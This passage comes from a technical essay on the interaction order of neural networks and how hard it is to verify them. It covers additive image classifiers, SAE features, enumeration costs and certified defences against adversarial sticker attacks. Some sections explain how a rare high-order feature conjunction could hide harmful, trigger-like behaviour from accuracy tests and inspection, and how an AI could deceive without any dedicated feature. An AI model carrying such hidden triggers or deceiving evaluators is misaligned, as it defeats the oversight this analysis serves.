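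The paper doesn't compare the system with a non-additive network that is trained on the same pictures and can combine distant tiles. The best rival, which reached 62.0%, was a different method that also used the text prompt behind each picture, and most of the others reused features from networks trained for other purposes. The 37-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of additivity. But no model can exceed 100%, so restricting the system to order one lowers accuracy by at most 1.06 points on this task. On a second collection, with 27 generators, the system reached 95.0%, so the loss could be as high as 5 points.

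Livne and colleagues also varied the tile size, using 20 generators and only 75 training pictures from each:

| Tile width in pixels | Accuracy from one tile | Tiles per picture | Accuracy from all tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.8% | 4,096 | 96.3% |
| 32 | 81.3% | 1,024 | 98.0% |
| 64 | 86.9% | 256 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 88.1% | 64 | 98.2% |
| 256 | 75.1% | 16 | 91.3% |
| 512 | 61.8% | 4 | 73.4% |
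| 1,024 (whole picture) | 51.7% | 1 | 51.7% |

Using the whole picture as one unit gives the worst result, even though merging tiles can't lower the best achievable accuracy. This is because the network has only 75 training examples from each generator when it uses whole pictures, compared with 19,200 when the same pictures are split into 64-pixel tiles.

The architecture supports this explanation. The tile network has three layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, each of which moves two positions at a time across its input. Each value in the first, second and third layers depends on a square of pixels 3, 7 and 15 wide, respectively. The network then averages over all positions and applies a linear classifier. So the system is also a sum of terms that each depend on one of many overlapping 15 × 15 pixel windows, and its order over pixels is at most 225, although a tile has 4,096 pixels.

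Livne and colleagues appear to have used the same network for every tile size. If so, the whole-picture version can compute the same functions as the 64-pixel version, apart from small differences at the edges of tiles. In that case, the drop from 98.6% to 51.7% gives no information about interaction order. A paper that plots accuracy loss against unit size should therefore also report the amount of training data and the design of the network that computes each term.

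The 15-pixel windows are slightly smaller than those of BagNet-17, whose top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 9.6 points below VGG-16's. Windows of about this size are nearly enough for recognising generators, but clearly not enough for recognising objects.

### A low-order task and a low-order network

If restricting a network to low order causes only a small drop in accuracy, that is evidence that low-order models can do the task in the chosen units, on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the unrestricted network is low-order. Suppose a model *f* adds up one score from each of three units and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The model f³ has the same sign as *f* on every input, so it gives the same answers and has the same accuracy. But cubing the sum produces a term that multiplies all three scores together, so f³ has order three.

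Brendel and Bethge suggest something close to the stronger claim, that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better fine-tuning, not through a qualitatively different strategy. Besides accuracy, they compared the models' logits, errors and responses to masking. BagNet-33's logits have a correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's, so even after the best linear rescaling they leave about 23% of the variance in VGG-16's logits unexplained (1 − 0.88² ≈ 0.23). Some of that remainder could also be additive over windows, because two separately trained BagNets wouldn't match perfectly either. The agreement also arises partly because both models tend to give the correct class a high score.

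Another of their tests scrambled each photograph into a texture that keeps local details but loses the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%. This is good evidence that VGG-16 relies heavily on local detail, but the loss of almost 11 points suggests that it also uses the overall arrangement. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, and the masking tests found more interactions between distant patches in the deeper networks.

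Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on many inputs. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. The SVHN model with one bilinear layer misclassifies 16.2% of the photographs and the best ordinary network misclassifies 12.0%, so they disagree on at least 4.2% and at most 28.2%.

On the abalone data, one low-order approximation certainly differs from the original function. One of the unrestricted models, a boosted set of decision trees, had an error of 0.512, while the pairwise model that Choi and colleagues fitted to its outputs had an error of only 0.425. A perfect copy would have had the same error, so the pairwise model must have left something out. The missing part may have been mostly noise that the trees had learned, but someone who studied only the pairwise model would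 not see it.

It is better to measure a network's own order directly. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) does this for a convolutional network with 98.5% accuracy on MNIST. The *mean dimension* is the average order of a function's terms, weighted by their variance. The two-switch alarm has three terms with equal variance, so its mean dimension is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3.

An image of 784 pixels has more than 10²³⁶ sets of pixels, each of which could have its own term. Calculating the mean dimension needs only one number per pixel, the share of variance that comes from terms containing that pixel. A term with *k* pixels is counted in *k* of these shares, so their sum is the mean dimension. The method assumes that pixels vary independently, which they don't in real images. Like accuracy, the mean dimension gives almost no weight to a term that is rarely active.

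### Behaviour too rare to affect accuracy

If two models give different answers on a fraction *p* of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most *p*, because they are either both right or both wrong on the rest. So if a network behaves unusually on 1 input in 100,000, replacing it with a model that lacks this behaviour but otherwise gives the same answers changes accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points.

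No ordinary test would detect such a change. The test set for the 25 generators has 10,000 pictures, so each one counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, ten times the largest possible effect. A random sample of that size has about a 90% chance of including none of the unusual inputs. Sampling error is about 0.1 points for a model with 99% accuracy, which is also far larger than the effect. Yet a system that handles ten million requests a day would show the behaviour about 100 times a day.

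Rare behaviour can have a high order. Suppose a network's features are independent and each is active half the time, and the network does something harmful only if 17 particular features are all active. This happens on 1 input in 131,072. Representing the behaviour takes a term of order 17, but an additive model that leaves it out loses less than 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. A small loss in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a harmful conjunction that someone checking features one at a time would miss.

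The bound also applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. Someone who knows which 17 features matter could activate them in every request, which would make *p* equal to 1.

### Using the restricted model itself

If a low-order model is accurate enough, people can deploy it instead of the unrestricted network, and they don't have to resolve the doubt about that network's order. The low-order model's design guarantees its order on every input, including rare and deliberately chosen ones. In the generator system, for example, no combination of separate tiles can have a joint effect on a logit. This also rules out part of the problem with rare behaviour, since a trigger can't depend on a conjunction of features in different tiles.

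Users of the restricted model have to accept a loss of accuracy, which may be 1 point for recognising generators but is much higher for some other tasks. The average also may not show which inputs the model gets wrong. If the right answer depends on an interaction for 1 input in 100,000, the restricted model can get all of those inputs wrong and lose only 0.001 points, even if they are the inputs that matter most.

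The individual terms also need checking. A tile of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 colour values, and even a window of 15 by 15 pixels contains 675. The tile network can respond to a rare pattern inside a window without any interaction between tiles. An interaction order of one does not limit the size of that response, so one tile with an extreme score could outweigh the other 255.

Livne and colleagues show how an order-one system can behave on inputs unlike its test data. They took the fine texture of a picture from one generator and added it to real photographs, plain grey fields and pictures from other generators. As they made the texture stronger, the system increasingly attributed all three kinds of image to the generator the texture came from. The system has no category for real photographs, so it has to assign them to some generator, but a picture's texture could evidently override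 its true source. Livne and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to fool the system.

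## Which units an enumeration argument should count

The system that recognises image generators has order one over its tiles, but an inspector would still have to check a function of 12,288 colour values. The number of interactions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model is to check. The total work is a better one:

total work = (number of terms × cost of checking one term) + cost of checking the encoder

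If some terms cost more than others, the product becomes a sum over the terms.

### What one term costs to check

The crudest way to check a term is to try every value it can receive. A single colour value in an ordinary image file has 256 possibilities, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000. A colour window of 33 by 33 pixels contains 3,267 colour values, so it has 256^3,267 possibilities, or about 10^7,868. The table applies this method to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and texts of 1,000 tokens.

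| What each term depends on | Terms | Possible inputs per term | Total checks, without the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value | 150,528 | 256 | 38.5 million |
| Two colour values | 11.3 billion | 65,536 | 7.4 × 10^14 |
| One token at a given position | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| One 33-pixel window, scored the same way everywhere | 1 | 10^7,868 | 10^7,868 |
| One SAE feature, rounded to 100 strengths | 98,304 | 100 | 9.8 million |

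A computer that tries a billion inputs per second would finish all single colour values in 0.04 seconds, all pairs in about nine days, and all triples in about 300,000 years. BagNet uses the same scoring function at every position, so only one function per class needs checking, but the computer would never finish trying every possible window. A pairwise model of colour values is therefore far easier to check by enumeration than an additive model of windows, although the pairwise model has a higher order.

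The last row appears to need few checks because the table leaves out the encoder. The 9.8 million checks cover what a model does with its features, but not when each feature is active. That depends on the SAE's encoder and on all the earlier layers of the language model, which can receive about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Including the encoder also prevents a model from seeming easy to check because f(x) was computed in advance and supplied as a unit. The remaining model then has one trivial term, but the encoder is as hard to check as the original model was.

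Trying every value is often unnecessary. If a term is a weight times a colour value, its extremes are at 0 and 255, so two evaluations are enough to find its range. For a network, *interval bound propagation* starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. One pass covers every input in the starting ranges, but the resulting ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons always carry the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two neurons as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

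### The case for each kind of unit

A claim that a model will never do something covers every input that anyone could send it, so raw inputs are the natural units for stating the claim. They need no encoder, and an attacker controls them directly. A claim about all arrays of pixel values also covers any effect of a camera's lens and sensor, because the camera's output is always such an array. However, a capable network probably has terms of very high order over raw inputs. Most harms also have no useful description at this level, since nobody can specify, for example, which combinations of characters make up a lie.

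Tokens and patches are coarser than characters and pixels, but people choose them before training, so retraining the model doesn't change them. An inspector can read and test the tokeniser's code. A claim about all token sequences covers every text, along with some sequences the tokeniser never produces because it would encode the same text differently. The vocabulary is also short enough to list, unlike the possible contents of a patch. However, an attacker can make changes smaller than these units. One misspelling can replace a token with several others, and a few altered pixels can change a patch's whole score.

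Learned features are the units closest to the model's computation and to the terms people use in safety claims. The claim "never misreports a failed test" is much easier to express with features for tests and reports than with characters. But someone has to verify the encoder, and the dictionary must stay stable. A checked list of SAE features may no longer apply after someone updates the model or trains an SAE of another size. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so checking its features doesn't cover the part it leaves out.

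One way to avoid depending on an SAE is to train a model without superposition, so that its features line up with its neurons. Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on activations removes superposition from their small models but increases their training error. They expect a language model with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse without superposition, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one. The drop in performance might be smaller in *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many blocks of neurons and use only a few of them for each input.

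They also warn that units that work only on a narrow range of inputs aren't enough for a safety claim. Models often assign orthogonal directions to features that occur together, so a small sample of similar texts can look free of superposition.

The right units depend on the claim. Tokens suit a claim that no single word can change a classifier's prediction, while a claim about deception probably needs features. For a claim about stickers on road signs, the important units are image regions.

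### Counting layer by layer

A network computes its output in steps, so one can also count the interactions within each step. For example, parity over 1,024 input bits is a single term of order 1,024, and a table of its values has 2^1,024 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^308. But a network can compute parity by multiplying the bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. This takes 512 steps in the first layer, 256 in the second, and 1,023 in total across ten layers. Each step has order two over its own inputs and a table with four rows, so an inspector has only 4,092 rows to check.

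Ordinary neurons can carry out these steps. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If *x* and *y* are bits written as 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1. The parity of the two bits is then

x + y − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

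If each layer computes polynomials of degree at most *k* in the previous layer's outputs, the result after *L* layers has degree at most k^L in the inputs, and some networks reach this limit. A product of degree *D* can't contain more than *D* different units, so the interaction order is also at most k^L. With the bits written as +1 or −1, the parity network has k = 2 and L = 10, which gives exactly 1,024. Each layer of the four-layer bilinear network that recognised house numbers only multiplies pairs, but the network's logits can have degree 16 in the pixels.

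The same rule fails if *k* is the interaction order of each step instead of its degree. A ReLU applied to one number has order one over that number. But if the number is x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), where the x's are bits, the neuron outputs 1 only when all *n* bits are 1, so it has order *n* over the bits. The count therefore has to treat the weighted sum as part of the step. This means counting by layers saves work only if each step uses few inputs. A neuron in a language model may add up 768 or more numbers, and its step can then have an order in the hundreds.

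Adler and colleagues found such small steps in networks trained on logical formulas. In their account, each pair of inputs that a network must combine gets a *code*, a set of neurons that receive both inputs. Every neuron in the code computes the same ReLU(x + y − 1), and the next layer combines their outputs. Different codes can share neurons, so a network can compute more combinations than it has neurons. By examining the signs of the weights, Adler and colleagues worked out everything that several small networks compute, without running the networks on data or training an SAE. Most of these networks have a single layer between input and output, and the work on deeper ones is preliminary.

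Shared neurons complicate the count. Suppose "x₃ and x₆" has a code of two neurons, and "x₂ and x₄" uses one of them as well. The shared neuron computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ − 1). If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are 1 and x₆ is 0, this neuron outputs 2 and the other neuron in the first code outputs 0. Their average is 1, the same as when x₃ and x₆ are both 1 and the other two are 0, so the network wrongly detects "x₃ and x₆". If the code had ten neurons and only one was shared, the false signal would be 0.2, which the next layer could ignore. An inspector who varied only x₃ and x₆ would miss this interference.

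### Correct steps and properties of the whole

In the parity network, checking the steps is enough because we know what every intermediate unit should compute. Each unit in the third layer, for example, should equal the parity of eight particular bits. If every step multiplies its two inputs correctly, the final output must be right. Trained networks have no such specification, so an inspector may understand what each step computes and still not know what the steps do together.

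A circuit can multiply two 1,024-bit numbers and output 1 if the product equals a fixed 2,048-bit number. Long multiplication takes roughly six million two-input steps, which a computer can check almost instantly. But to find an input that makes the circuit output 1, the inspector has to factor the fixed number. If that number is well chosen, nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. An attacker who chose the two factors already knows such an input. More generally, deciding whether a circuit of two-input steps ever outputs 1 is the *satisfiability problem*, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

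Even an order-one model can have a harmful property that no single term shows. For example, a lending model might adjust an applicant's score slightly for postcode, school and first name. Each adjustment may look harmless, but together they can systematically lower the scores of one ethnic group, even though the model has no feature for ethnicity. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine the combined adjustments across the people who actually apply.

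Olah acknowledges part of this problem. He writes that claims about small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning, but are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour. He expects that, with enough effort, people could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits. The multiplication example suggests that this will be possible only for some claims, or for networks designed to be easy to check.

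### Guarantees against stickers

Some claims don't require anyone to read the terms. Suppose an attacker can put a sticker anywhere in a picture and choose every pixel inside it. Researchers call this an adversarial patch, but "sticker" avoids confusion with the patches that serve as units. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with stickers covering 3% of the image and caused it to misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs. Each of the network's final features can depend on a region 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the photograph, so one sticker can influence most of these features.

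In a BagNet, a sticker can affect only the windows that overlap it. If the sticker is *p* pixels wide, the windows are *r* pixels wide and neighbouring windows start *s* pixels apart, it overlaps at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

windows along each side. For a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and 17-pixel windows that start 8 pixels apart, this gives six. At most 36 of the 676 windows can change, whatever the network's weights are.

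This limit isn't enough, because a single window with an extreme score can outweigh the others. Clipped BagNet, an early defence, bounds each window's score before averaging. BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura (2021) present in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, goes further by restricting each window to a yes-or-no vote for each class.

Suppose 400 of the 676 windows vote for "dog" and 310 vote for "wolf" (a window can vote for both). The sticker reaches at most 36 windows. In the worst case, all of them voted for "dog" and against "wolf", and the attacker reverses both votes. The lead falls by 72, from 90 to 18, so the answer is still "dog". A more precise test uses the actual votes at each possible position of the sticker. If the 36 windows there contributed only 10 to the lead, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most 46. Metzen and Yatsura found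 that this test typically raised the share of images with a guarantee by about 3 percentage points.

For a 32-pixel sticker, the guarantee covers about 10^7,398 possible contents in each of 37,249 positions, yet the test needs only one run of the network and some addition. The guarantee relies on which windows a sticker can reach, so it holds for any weights and doesn't require understanding what the windows respond to.

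For each class, PatchGuard instead sets negative window scores to zero, removes the region with the highest total score and adds up the rest. The region is as large as the area a sticker can affect. Suppose the windows outside the sticker give "wolf" a total of 20. If the attacker makes the windows under the sticker score 1,000, the defence removes them. If the attacker keeps their total below that of the strongest genuine region, the defence removes the genuine region, which takes away at least as much as the attacker added. Either way, "wolf" ends up with at most 20.

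In the worst case for the correct class, the attacker reduces the scores under the sticker to zero and the defence then removes the strongest remaining region. If "dog" still scores 35, the attack can't make "wolf" win. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the correct class stays ahead of every other class in this way for every sticker position, no sticker of that size can change the answer.

PatchGuard's final scores don't have order one over the windows, because one window's score can determine whether the defence removes another. The guarantee depends on limits on how many window scores a sticker can affect and how much those can change the final scores. Additivity makes both limits easy to calculate, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

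### Accuracy with a guarantee

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and for which it can prove that no sticker of the given size would change the answer. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compare several defences on ImageNet with stickers covering 2% of the image:

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
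| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask with a vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The comparison doesn't include BagCert. On CIFAR-10, its ordinary accuracy was 86% and its certified accuracy against stickers of 5 by 5 pixels was 60%. It tested 10,000 images in 43 seconds.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, including one in which every patch interacts with every other. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides a sticker wherever it is. PatchCleanser guarantees a correct answer for an image if the classifier answers correctly under every pair of masks. If someone then adds a sticker, one of the masks hides it, and the answer stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under a mask that leaves the sticker visible, some second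 mask hides the sticker and restores the correct answer, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

This takes more computation because the classifier has to process many masked copies of each image. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many strong defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. It explains the trade-off between computation and accuracy by the size of the window of the image that each feature can depend on. Smaller windows reduce the computation needed for a guarantee, but they also reduce accuracy. The paper's own system uses small windows in the early layers, so that it can compute those layers once, and larger ones in the later layers, where it applies the masks.

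PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a safer figure than CertMask's higher one. CertMask uses a single round of masks that hide every possible sticker position *k* times. If the answers on the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly *k* times, it returns that class. The paper's theorems concern how many masks this takes. They don't appear to rule out a sticker that makes a wrong class appear exactly *k* times while the other masked copies keep the correct answer, in which case the rule could return the wrong class.

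These certificates start from a clean test image, but a deployed system may receive an image that already has a sticker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if the usual masking certificate covers a clean image and a sticker changes the classifier's answer, the certificate can't cover the altered image. One mask hides the sticker and restores the original answer, so the masked copies can't all agree with the changed answer. Their system uses up to four masks at once and treats clean and altered images differently. On ImageNet, it reached 35.1% certified accuracy for altered images with stickers 16 pixels wide. The proof assumes that every input is a normal image with at most one sticker.

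All these guarantees are narrow, since each covers only small changes, within a stated size, to one image. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which extends the approach to systems that locate objects, notes that PatchGuard's masking offers only limited protection against several stickers at once. Still, the results show that people can prove something about an astronomical number of inputs without listing terms, and that a high interaction order doesn't rule this out.

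### Whether to aim for a complete list

Olah, like Elhage and colleagues, hoped to list every feature, although he gives the plan a significant chance of failing. One obstacle is the number of features, but he suggests that they may form families. Image networks, for instance, contain detectors for the same curve at many angles, and some neurons in language models seem to represent a particular token in a particular language. If the members of a family work the same way, one argument could cover all of them. An inspector might then check 1,000 words and 50 languages instead of 50,000 combinations. AI systems could also do the checking, but he worries about whether people should trust them. Their mistakes might coincide with the failures of other safety methods.

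More basically, a catalogue lists what a network represents but doesn't explain how the network uses it. A route planner that compares thousands of journeys may always avoid a certain bridge without having a variable for "avoid the bridge". The behaviour comes from the comparison, so a list of the program's variables would not reveal it. A network could similarly behave deceptively without a separate feature for deception. Some features may also have no meaning outside the computation they belong to, like a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. A larger dictionary doesn't help with either problem, and one with an entry for every training example would be complete but useless.

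Research from early 2025 suggests two responses. Leask and colleagues conclude from their stitching and meta-SAE experiments that larger SAEs alone are unlikely to produce one set of units for every purpose. They aren't certain that a unique set of units exists, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Adler and colleagues still aim for complete explanations, but want to read them from the weights. They argue that a circuit built from SAE features shows which features affected others on a particular input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs.

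Choosing units by task seems sensible for finding problems, since a dictionary that reveals a dangerous feature is useful even if it misses others. It is less satisfactory for supporting a claim that something never happens, because a different dictionary might reveal a feature or interaction that the first one missed. Adler and colleagues' approach addresses this better, but so far it has produced complete explanations only for very small networks.

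### What a report of low order should state

Anyone who reports that a model has a low interaction order should state the units, the encoder that computes them, the capacity of each term, the distribution of inputs, and how much of the model the description covers. The table gives this information for two results from earlier sections, Livne and colleagues' generator classifier and Ma and colleagues' feature-switching experiments.

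| | Generator classifier | SAE features in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tiles of 64 by 64 pixels that don't overlap | The 16 most active features at one token |
| Encoder | A program that cuts up the picture | The language model up to that layer and the SAE's encoder |
| Capacity of a term | A small convolutional network on 12,288 colour values | One number for each feature, which is either on or off |
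| Distribution | Any picture for the order, and pictures from 25 generators for the accuracy | Prompts from six tasks, with each feature kept half the time |
| Coverage | The whole logit | Typically 92–98% of the variance from switching those features |

A report of coverage should give the share of variance and where it was measured. The 92–98%, for instance, applies to one layer and one token position at a time. The share of variance can hide a rare but harmful term, so a safety claim should also give the largest effect the omitted terms could have on any allowed input, or state that nobody has found such a limit.
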